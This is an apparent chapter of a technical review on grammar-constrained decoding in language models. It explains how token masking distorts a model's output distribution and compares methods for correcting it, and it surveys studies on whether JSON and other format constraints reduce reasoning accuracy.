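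The sum can be computed when the list of permitted outputs is short, and Nie and colleagues used such lists to measure how far masking departs from the exact restriction. They report the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It runs from 0 to 1, and in the digits example it is 1/2 − 1/17, or 0.44. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, which means the masked model produced almost entirely different strings from those that are likely under the exact restriction.

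### What a masked step costs

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a mask moves the probabilities at one step. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the masked distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The mask multiplies every surviving probability by the same factor, $1/Z$, so the average is easy to work out:

$$\sum_{i \in V} p'_i \log_2 \frac{p'_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i \in V} p'_i \log_2 \frac{1}{Z} = \log_2 \frac{1}{Z}$$

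In the 91 example, $Z$ is 0.26 and the extra surprise is about 1.9 bits, which equals the 1.35 nats given earlier. The extra surprise is one bit for a mask that removes half the probability, and about a seventieth of a bit for a mask that removes one per cent.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that, by this measure, the masked distribution is closer to the model's own than any other distribution over the permitted tokens. The total change over a whole reply is the sum of $\log_2(1/Z_t)$ over the steps, averaged over the replies that the masked model writes.

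Although masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, the total change may be larger than necessary. In the digits example, a string that begins with 1 adds no KL divergence from the model's original distribution, while 00000 adds one bit at each of four steps, so masking gives an average of two bits. The exact restriction gives $\log_2(32/17)$, about 0.9 bits, which is the minimum for any distribution over the 17 strings. The rule itself therefore accounts for 0.9 bits, and a better sampling method can remove only the other 1.1 bits, which come from enforcing the rule one token at a time.

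A mask may exclude most of the probability at a step without causing this second kind of distortion. Suppose every permitted reply has to start with an opening brace, but the model is more likely to begin with "The answer is" and gives the brace a probability of only 0.001. The brace lowers the log probability of every permitted reply by the same amount, about ten bits, so masking at this step doesn't change how likely those replies are relative to one another.

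This matters in an example from Reddy and colleagues, where a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the answer in a JSON field. The answer is 14, but under the mask the model wrote 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. The feasible mass was close to zero at the first few tokens. Reddy and colleagues attribute the error to the forced opening, which makes the model begin with text it would hardly ever have written and can change its later answer. If they are right, the exact restriction would have much the same problem, because its replies begin with the same tokens.

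### Getting closer to the exact distribution

Software can sample from the exact distribution by letting the model write freely and discarding every reply that breaks the rule. In the digits example, a little more than half of the attempts follow the rule. In the brackets experiment, Qwen3-8B would have produced a valid string about once in ten million attempts.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking, with $h$ set to 1 for every permitted token. After each reply, it lowers its estimates of $h$ using the probability that the mask removed along the way, so a single 00000 is enough to show that the unmasked model would rarely complete a valid reply after an initial 0. The estimates eventually converge on the true values, but this can take a very long time because, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains, the method has to encounter each error before it can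 avoid it, and longer outputs allow exponentially more errors.

Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from the open model Mistral-7B. On one programming problem where ASAp converged quickly, it produced 1,588 correct solutions, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69, compared with 363 for masking. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems.

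Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several unfinished replies going at once. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the software extends each reply by one token, updates its weight, and then copies replies with high weights and drops those with low ones. If the software extends replies by masking, it can update each weight by multiplying it by the feasible mass at that step. A string that begins with 0 then loses half its weight at each of the next four digits, and copies of strings that begin with 1 tend to replace it. With enough unfinished replies, the results approach the exact distribution. Dang and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by training a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. Software can compute the simpler model's chance of satisfying the constraint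 by the end of the reply, and it uses that chance to guide each step.

AdapTrack goes back and changes earlier tokens, as a programmer would on finding that `matrix_rank` no longer exists. Once the mask blocks "rank", the corrected probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" about 0.9% of the time (0.55 ÷ 60.46), and otherwise deletes it and picks another first token.

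Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions from the TensorFlow library whose names gained a longer prefix in version 2. The open model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the correct new name 7.16% of the time without a mask, 18.38% with one and 54.89% with backtracking. They built this test to provoke the problem, so the gain is unusually large. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the same model's score rose from 35.6% with a mask to 49.3% with backtracking.

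Özgü and colleagues estimate $h$ in advance. They have a model write 1,000 replies without a mask, note which are valid, and train a small program to predict validity from the parser's position and the candidate token. While the model writes, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to each permitted token's logit. The better of their two full versions came closer to the exact distribution than masking did on 12 of 14 grammars for a programming task, with a divergence about four times lower on average. It took 2.5 seconds per reply, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were more mixed, and masking did better on one.

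Getting closer to the exact distribution doesn't always produce better output. On the sign-language task, Tuccio and colleagues compared greedy masked decoding with methods that drew ten candidates and corrected or reranked them. None did meaningfully better, and a full sequential Monte Carlo method scored 0.236, against 0.339 for greedy decoding. The correction may not be at fault, since that method also used extra checks on the translation and ten candidates may be too few. But the model's own ranking of permitted outputs may also have been poor, in which case reproducing it faithfully wouldn't help.

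### What the model would have said under the rule

The question of what a model would have said under a rule has at least two answers. Masking is like stopping a driver at each closed bridge, which he didn't know was closed, and making him take another road from there without turning back. The exact restriction is like recording thousands of his journeys with every bridge open and keeping only those that happened to avoid the same bridges.

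Masking blocks a forbidden token only when the model reaches it, so the output reflects neither what the model would have written freely nor its own ranking of the permitted texts. A masked model may write `matrix_power` even though `linalg.matrix_rank` was by far its most likely option after the forbidden name.

The exact restriction also has a weakness when the model rarely follows the rule unprompted. It then describes what the model writes in very unusual cases, which may be unusual in other ways too. For example, Qwen3-8B produces one valid bracket string in ten million, and such rare strings are a poor guide to how it would write brackets if prompted to.

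Neither procedure shows what the model would write if the prompt described the rule, because that description would change the network's scores. The exact restriction leaves the scores alone and only selects among the texts they make likely.

### Output intent

Li and colleagues say that masking distorts a model's "output intent". Formally, they require only that masking preserve the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs. This is a reasonable engineering goal, but it is doubtful whether a probability distribution expresses an intention.

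The word seems apt in the PyTorch example. The two names the model rated most likely both compute a rank, the surrounding code needs a rank, and `matrix_power` would defeat that purpose. But the purpose was first the programmer's, who had named the unfinished function `matrix_rank`. The model's probabilities fit that purpose, which is some evidence that the network represents it, but a good guess about what a programmer wants would produce the same probabilities.

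The digits example is harder to describe this way, because a model that gives all 32 strings the same probability doesn't intend to write any particular one, yet masking changes its distribution drastically. Developers can also flatten or sharpen the probabilities with the temperature setting, and it would be odd if that changed what the model intended.

Intentions often leave details open. Someone can intend to buy fruit without having settled on pears, and a spread of probabilities over pears, plums and apples would fit that intention well. But the intention would then be whatever the likely outputs have in common, which a list of probabilities doesn't identify. The planned "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet is a better candidate for an intention, because researchers found it in the model's activations rather than its scores.

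"Output disposition" would be a more accurate term. The probabilities describe how strongly the model tends towards each text, and the exact restriction preserves their relative strengths among the permitted texts. This explains what is wrong with `matrix_power` without assuming that the model intended anything.

### Why exact correction does not help with 91

In the 91 example, the reply is complete after one word, so "Yes" and "No" are both certain to be valid. Masking is therefore already exact, by Alpay and Senturk's result. The corrected probabilities are still 0.77 for "Yes" and 0.23 for "No", so ASAp and AdapTrack would have nothing to correct, and the rule itself accounts for all 1.9 bits.

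With a small change to the example, exact correction can even make the answer worse. Suppose a reply counts as valid only if the model would have stopped after one word on its own. The model might stop after "Yes" half the time, but after "No" only a fifth of the time, because it usually goes on to give a reason. The exact restriction then weights "Yes" by 0.20 × 0.5 and "No" by 0.06 × 0.2, which raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.89. This accurately reflects the model's one-word replies, but in this example most of those replies are wrong.

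The mask removes the model's working, and reweighting "Yes" and "No" cannot restore it. The unmasked model concludes that 91 is not prime mainly in replies that begin with "Let", all of which the rule forbids. If every one of those replies would have reached that conclusion, the unmasked model would say that 91 is not prime at least 76% of the time (0.70 for "Let" plus 0.06 for "No"). Someone who asks what the model would have answered under the rule may well mean its eventual conclusion, put into a permitted word. Neither formula gives the probability of that conclusion, because both leave out every reply that starts with a forbidden token. To get it, the software would have to let the model write its working first and apply the mask only to the answer.

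## Whether format rules make models reason worse

In the 91 example, a mask on the first word removes the model's working, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. But the example's numbers are invented, and real schemas are often less strict. Many JSON schemas put a text field for reasoning before the answer field, so the model can still work through the problem. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models solve fewer problems under format rules like these. Scores often fall, but developers who use a mask usually also ask for the format in the prompt, and the early studies didn't separate the mask's effect from the prompt's.

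### The dispute of 2024

The argument began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared three ways of answering. The models replied in prose, in JSON because the prompt asked for it, or in JSON mode, a setting that OpenAI and other companies offered for producing valid JSON. The reasoning tasks were school-level maths problems, puzzles that ask for the last letters of several names, and puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the models on the first two tasks:

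| Model and task | Prose | JSON by request | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, last letters | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally harm it more. Their table includes exceptions to both claims. Gemini did better on the last-letter puzzles when the prompt asked for JSON, and Llama's maths score fell more when the prompt asked for JSON than in JSON mode.

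The order of the fields explains at least one of the scores near zero. In every JSON-mode reply that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to the last-letter puzzles, the answer field came before the reasoning field, so the reasoning couldn't help the model find the answer.

Parsing failures probably explain another large drop in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on the maths problems in prose and 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in about 60% of its JSON replies to these problems. A reply that a parser can't read may still contain a sound calculation. The same model scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields.

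Format rules also helped on some tasks. When Gemini had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, it was right 41.6% of the time when it answered in prose and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction helped by limiting the model to the possible answers.

They later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's schema interface, which uses a true grammar mask. On maths, the model scored 94.6% when answering in prose, 87.2% when asked to follow a format, and 91.7% with the mask. On the other two tasks, it also scored at least slightly higher with the mask than with the request alone.

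The company .txt soon published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company makes software for structured generation, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Kurt checked the data that Tam and colleagues had released and found that they had used different prompts for prose and JSON mode. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields, so even a person couldn't have guessed the required format from it.

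Kurt also showed how much a model's score depends on the way its answers are extracted. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract the answers from prose. On the same set of recorded last-letter replies, a strict search pattern gave a score of 35%, the second model 57%, and a more flexible pattern 61%.

With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with a mask than without one. It scored 78% against 77% on maths, 77% against 73% on last letters and 44% against 41% on the swaps. The last-letter gain was six puzzles out of 150, and the mask in that test allowed only answers of exactly four capital letters, which makes it a validity constraint as well as a format constraint.

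Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran these tests and mostly confirmed Kurt's results for Llama. GPT-4o mini, however, did worse on the swaps under the schema mask, scoring 65.9% against 92.7% in prose, with three worked examples in each prompt. Its scores on maths and last letters were close in the two formats.

Structured output can hurt, as Castillo concluded from this result, but his other figures suggest that the mask wasn't the main cause here. Under the schema mask, the model scored 89.8% on the swaps without worked examples, and adding them to the prompt lowered its score by 24 points. With the examples, JSON mode and function calling did about as badly as the schema mask, at 62.6% and 69.5%.

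### The same request with and without a mask

To measure the effect of a mask, researchers have to keep the prompt the same and change only the decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) made this comparison with ten models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The models attempted 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. Every format had a reasoning field before the answer field.

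Each model answered freely, then with a request for the format, then with the same kind of request and a mask. Lee and colleagues marked correct answers as correct even if the reply broke the format, so that parsing failures wouldn't be counted as reasoning errors. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across tasks, formats and several versions of the prompt.

| Model | Free accuracy (%) | Request only | Request and mask |
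|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

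Lee and colleagues tested where the loss came from in the first six models, which are open. They compared results question by question for all 72 combinations of six models, three tasks and four formats, and found a difference larger than chance would explain in 39. In 36 of these, the effect was already there with the request alone, while in the other three it appeared only under the mask.

Averaged over the open models, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.3% with the request and to 55.7% with the mask added. The mask accounts for 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost, or a little over a quarter. That share is small, but the count of 36 to 3 understates it, because a combination in which the request lowers accuracy and the mask doubles the loss still counts among the 36.

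Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points on maths when the prompt asked for JSON, and 12.7 when the mask was also applied. For SmolLM3, the losses were 11.9 and 22.8 points. But the mask could also help. Nemotron lost 24.7 points when the prompt asked for maths in LaTeX, but only 4.2 with the mask.

Lee and colleagues left out the comparison in which a mask is used but the prompt doesn't mention the format, because this combination produced incoherent output. Their result therefore shows only what a mask adds when the prompt already requests the format. The request probably raises the feasible mass, which leaves less for the mask to remove. Still, only 55.7% of the unmasked replies followed the requested format, compared with 92.2% of the masked ones.

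### Reasoning before formatting

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, it should shrink when the model reasons first and formats afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried this by letting the model answer freely and then asking it to put its answer into the format, or by switching on its thinking mode so that it reasoned before starting the formatted reply.

Answering first and formatting afterwards significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. Thinking improved it in 43 but worsened it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. Many of these runs used the mask. With the fullest prompt and a JSON mask, Qwen3-8B lost 16.7 points on maths when it answered and formatted in one reply, but 2.0 when it answered freely first.

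Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, even without thinking, and on the logic puzzles the format often helped them. Asking for a format therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues can't say whether the companies trained for this, since the weights are closed. All three models are small or fast versions that their makers sell cheaply, so the result doesn't depend on having the largest model available.

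GPT-5.4 nano also shows the clearest damage from a mask. On maths, it lost 2.7 points when asked for XML and 59.4 when the mask was on. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result, and its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With a JSON mask, it did slightly better on maths than when it answered freely.

Lee and colleagues think the company trained the model to write under JSON schemas and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars. The XML grammar forbade the signs < and > inside the reasoning, where a solution with inequalities would normally use them. This flaw alone can't explain the collapse, because the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask.

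### What a request does by itself

A format request can change the reasoning from the first pass, and it visibly affects the reply's length. Lee and colleagues found that the formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of the pairs they compared, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the format changed the reply's length the most, in either direction, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

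Some of those changes are noise, however. The models gave one randomly sampled reply per question, so some answers would also have changed between two free replies from the same model. The figures for answers that changed from right to wrong, about 24% without a mask and 26% with one, therefore overstate the format's effect.

Requests for a format also affect tasks that involve no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeats a test in which models answer prompts such as "Name a tree" with one word, but asks for the word in a data format. The answers became slightly more conventional on average, with their measured surprise falling from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Individually, six of the 44 models changed significantly, all towards the most common answers.

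Lee and colleagues found that asking for LaTeX in writing tasks, without masking any tokens, lowered quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points in the five models they tested. The loss remained when they removed the LaTeX commands before a judging model read the text, so the markup's effect on the judge doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

Other results suggest that format requests are often harmless for capable models. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in JSON, XML and YAML. They varied both the format and the description of the assistant's role to find out which affected the answers. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

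Yuan and colleagues reached that figure by counting each of the 24 pairs of task and format (eight tasks, three formats) twice, once at a stricter threshold for significance and once at a looser one. The format had a significant effect at the stricter threshold in two of the 24 pairs. JSON lowered accuracy on the swaps task from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy on the last-letters task from 94.0% to 97.7%. With 24 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

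The format may still have had an effect in the other pairs. On a test about running computer systems, JSON raised accuracy from 25.0% to 33.0%, but the difference wasn't significant. The main experiments only requested the format, so they provide no direct evidence about masks. They do show that the large losses reported in 2024 don't generalise to every model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly reports that the same format prompt can be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weaker ones.

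### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues go further than Lee and colleagues. They argue that when the prompt and expected format stay the same, a mask doesn't harm the answer and often improves it. They support this with a theorem and experiments on eleven open models.

The theorem concerns a model that has finished its reasoning and is about to answer. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the reasoning it has written, and $y^*$ the right answer. If the mask permits $y^*$, the formula for masked replies gives

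$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{P(y^* \mid x, r)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ \ge\ P(y^* \mid x, r)$$

The inequality holds because each feasible mass $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing a probability by it can't make the probability smaller. If the mask removes any probability on the way to the right answer, that answer becomes strictly more likely. Under greedy decoding, a model that would have written the right answer without the mask still writes it, because each token of that answer was the most probable at its step and remains so when the mask removes others.

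In the 91 example, the mask permits the right answer, "No", and the model has written no reasoning. The mask raises the probability of "No" from 0.06 to 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.23, an almost fourfold increase that is consistent with the theorem.

Yet the user is worse off, because the unmasked model would usually have gone on to say that 91 is not prime. The theorem leaves out replies that begin with "Let". It assumes the reasoning is the same with and without the mask, but here the mask stops the model from writing any. If "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13, so no" itself counts as a right answer, then the mask forbids a right answer and the theorem doesn't apply.

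The result is much more useful if the mask is applied after the model has worked through the problem. Suppose the model has written "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13" and now gives "No" a probability of 0.80, "So" 0.18 and "Yes" 0.02. (These numbers are also invented.) A yes-or-no mask then raises "No" to 0.80 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.98. Removing "So" does no harm, because it would probably have led to the same conclusion.

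Nguyen and colleagues prove no such guarantee for masks on the reasoning itself. A mask that excludes both good and bad lines of reasoning can raise or lower accuracy. When they forced four models to begin with "Let's think step by step" on the 2026 AIME problems, three improved, but Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

A mask can also forbid the right answer without anyone noticing. Many models put JSON inside a Markdown code fence, a row of marks that sets off a block of code. A developer may accept such a reply, but a mask that requires it to start with an opening brace forbids it. The problem is harder with programs, because a grammar for a full programming language may reject some valid ones. *Language Models Need Some Space* reports that overly restrictive rules of this sort can significantly impair a model's ability to write working code.

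### Where the gains came from

The largest gain from adding a validity constraint was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B on last-letter puzzles. The model reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. It scored 53.6% when the mask enforced only the JSON format and 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters.

Nguyen and colleagues give examples of the mistakes that the mask fixed. In one reply, the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the mask, which stopped it from ending the answer too early, it answered "oyaa". This is close to the opposite of suppression, since the mask made the answer match the reasoning the model had already written.

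Other gains came from how answers were graded. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school-level maths in unmasked JSON and 86.7% with a mask. Only 0.2% of its unmasked replies had the expected format, and Nguyen and colleagues counted the rest as wrong.

This probably explains why they found gains where Lee and colleagues found small losses. If unreadable replies count as wrong, a mask can raise the score just by making replies readable. Lee and colleagues accepted right answers in any format, so their scores measure only whether the answers got better or worse. Both results would be correct if a mask made nearly every reply readable but slightly worsened the reasoning in some.

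The strict marking can also hide the harm a mask does. In some of the unmasked replies that Nguyen and colleagues counted as failures, the model worked through the puzzle in prose and put the JSON at the end. A mask that allows only JSON from the first token would have blocked that prose. On last letters in JSON, Llama 3 8B scored 0% without a mask and 2.0% with one, compared with 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. The rise from 0% to 2.0% doesn't show that the mask was harmless, because the 0% excludes any unmasked replies that had the right answer in the wrong place.

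### Tuned models and small models

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested eleven models, some base and some tuned to follow instructions. With token masking, the base models often did better, while the tuned models often did worse on text generation tasks but stayed about the same on classification.

Schall and de Melo's explanation is that the mask pushes a tuned model away from the phrasing it would most likely produce and into structured text to which it gives less probability. In the 91 example, this would mean that tuning teaches the model to begin with "Let me check" and the mask then blocks those words. They also found that masked models gained more from worked examples than unmasked models did. This fits the idea that a prompt can prepare a model for the mask, although the examples made results worse in Castillo's test.

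The evidence that masks do harm is strongest for very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short arithmetic, logic and similar problems. When the prompt requested JSON, 19.7% of answers were right and 61.5% of replies fitted the schema. With a mask that left room only for the answer, every reply fitted the schema but only 11.0% of answers were right.

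The arithmetic results show how this can happen. Without the mask, the models got 32.2% of the problems right, but only 3.3% of their replies were both right and valid, so about nine in ten right answers were in replies that broke the schema. With the mask, the share of replies that were both right and valid rose to 5.3%, which agrees with the theorem. The mask removed the other right answers because they came in forbidden forms, some of which may have included written steps.

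Ray's most striking result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema under both methods, but 91.5% were correct when JSON was requested in the prompt and only 48.0% when a mask enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180.

If the mask had removed only invalid entries, this result would have been extremely unlikely. The unmasked model wrote correct, valid entries 91.5% of the time, and by the theorem a mask that permits those entries can only make them more likely. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. It may have been the prompt, or the engine may have forbidden some entries that the schema allows. A program that checks JSON normally accepts the fields in any order and with any spacing, while a masking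 engine may allow only one order and one layout. In an earlier experiment, Mistral 7B's maths score fell by 11 points when an engine made a similar error and blocked some legal tokens.

Ray's other results support the same conclusion. SmolLM2, one of the three small models, became more accurate under the mask, and its accuracy depended on which of two serving engines ran it. In a smaller test, models scored 26.8% when the schema had room only for the answer and 40.7% when they solved the problem first and then put the answer into the schema. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint late.

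### What a lower score can show

A model asked in its prompt to answer in JSON can still begin with "Let me check", because the request doesn't block any tokens. If it begins another way, either the network gave "Let me check" a low probability or the random draw picked something else. So when the request alone lowers accuracy, no outside rule has stopped the model from writing a reasoning step. Most likely, the request changed what the network computed, and so changed the reasoning itself. The network might also have represented a useful step and left it out to fit the format, which would be closer to suppression. The wrong answer would be the same in either case, so it can't show which happened.

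In most of these experiments, a mask that lowered accuracy is unlikely to have suppressed an answer the model had already computed, because the answer field accepted almost any text. The XML mask allowed GPT-5.4 nano to write most of its correct answers, so the model could have put them in the answer field if it had already computed them. Instead, it wrote a placeholder in a reply less than half the usual length. This looks more like prevention, because the forward passes that would have computed the answers never ran.

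Even this explanation is only likely, because a model that found the right answer but didn't use it could give the same wrong answer as a model that never found it.

A steady score also doesn't show that nothing was blocked. In the earlier flight-search example, the mask could block a remark about the user's dates while every required field was correct, and no accuracy test would detect the loss. Scores can even rise when a format blocks what a model would otherwise have written. On the logic puzzles, Lee and colleagues found that Nemotron started its free-form replies with a table and filled it in before working through the clues. JSON led it to reason in order, and it solved more puzzles.

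To find out whether a mask blocked a thought, researchers would have to examine the model's activations at the point where the mask first rejects a token. They could train a probe to read answers from activations, then use it on a separate set of questions that the model gets right without a mask and wrong with one. If the probe detected the right answer before the mask acted, and changing those activations changed what the unmasked model went on to write, that would be good evidence that the mask had blocked an answer the model already had. If the answer appeared only in later forward passes of the unmasked reply, the mask would have stopped the model from working it out.

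## When the forbidden words were the working-out

Some words report a thought the speaker already has, while others are part of how the speaker reaches it. Someone who gives out their phone number is only reporting it, and would still know it if they weren't allowed to speak. Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper writes down 2,082 because they will need it two lines later, and most people couldn't find the product if they weren't allowed to write.

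A mask that blocks "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13" removes only a report if the network has already found the factors. If the network can find them only by writing, the mask also keeps it from finding them. One way to tell is to remove the words and see whether the answer changes.

### What each written step adds

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A forward pass goes through the stack once. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but only the layers above it can use its results, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a pass can perform, however hard the question is.

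Writing out an intermediate result gets around this limit. When the software appends "7" to the reply, the next pass takes it as input at the first layer and can use every layer to work on it. The stored activations can't replace this, because each layer can read only what lower layers produced at earlier positions, so a result from the top layer can return to the first only as a written token.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how computer scientists have made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of gates that compute NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates can take any number of inputs. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with a depth that stays the same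 as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

A transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The same limit applies if the number of steps also grows only logarithmically. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

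### A theorem about masks with no room for working

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied these results to masks. If a grammar allows only a finite list of answers, such as "Yes" and "No", the longest answer limits how many passes the model gets, however long the question is. Under this mask, the model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

One example is deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. This is one of the hardest problems in a class called NL, which most researchers believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every map when it has to begin with "Yes" or "No". *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about whether two points in a network are connected. With enough written steps, a suitable transformer could find the answer by following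 the streets one at a time.

In theory, the remedy is to extend the grammar so that the model can write out its working before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any computation with polynomially many steps, there is a transformer that can carry it out under a suitably enlarged grammar by writing out each step. So a mask that leaves room for working need not reduce what a model can compute.

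The theorem covers only finite lists of answers, so it doesn't apply to a JSON schema with an open text field. It also depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NL. Even the question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time is open, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. The positive half of the theorem shows only that a suitable transformer exists, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that this doesn't mean a model can learn to use its written steps well.

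The theorem's most important limit for the 91 example is that it covers only problems whose inputs can grow without bound. It doesn't apply to a single number, because a network could have memorised that 91 is 7 times 13. We need experiments to find out whether a real model has to write out its working for a question of ordinary size.

### Turning the mask on and off

Banerjee and colleagues also built a practical version, CRANE, which lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, in their maths tests a double angle bracket. The software then enforces the grammar until the closing marker. They tested nine models on school-level word problems with letters in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them:

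| Model | No working, no mask | No working, mask | Working, no mask | Working, then mask (CRANE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

When the models wrote no working, the mask made almost no difference. For eight of the nine models, the first two scores were within two points of each other. CRANE scored between 3 and 18 points higher than the mask without working. So going without working lowered the models' accuracy, and the mask did harm only by leaving no room for working.

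Invalid formulas seem to have hidden the benefit of working for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 29% both with a mask alone and with working alone, but 18% of the formulas it wrote after free working were invalid. With CRANE, only 6% were invalid and its score rose to 38%.

In a second test, models translated arguments into formal logic. Here even the ordinary grammar let them reason in comments, and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with that grammar's mask (39.4%) than when it reasoned freely without one (32.0%). CRANE raised its score to 46.3%.

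### Asking for structure and enforcing it

*Capacity, Not Format* compares a wider range of methods on 100 competition maths problems of the hardest grade. Some methods only ask for a structure in the prompt, and others enforce one through the model company's interface. None is known to use a grammar mask, so the study is more relevant to the need for working than to masks.

The main comparison used prompts alone. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in prose, and another for a long JSON object with fields for restating the problem, listing the known values, choosing a strategy, and solving and checking each step. A control prompt asked for nearly the same content in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of long instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the simple prompt, 80.7% with the control and 52.5% with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with each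 of the three prompts.

Most of Haiku's loss came from a length limit. The software stopped replies at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%, less than five points below its prose score. Haiku could mostly do the working inside JSON given enough space. Sonnet's result is also less reliable than it looks, since two later runs with the same JSON prompt gave 60% and 63%, which the study attributes to a change in the company's service.

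GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit but still fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. A further set of runs with this model included two enforced interfaces:

| Condition | What restricted the reply | Correct (%) | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | Nothing | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode | The interface, which required valid JSON but no particular fields | 51 | 436 |
| Long JSON format | The prompt only | 34 | 852 |
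| Forced tool call | The interface, which required a tool call | 10 | 328 |

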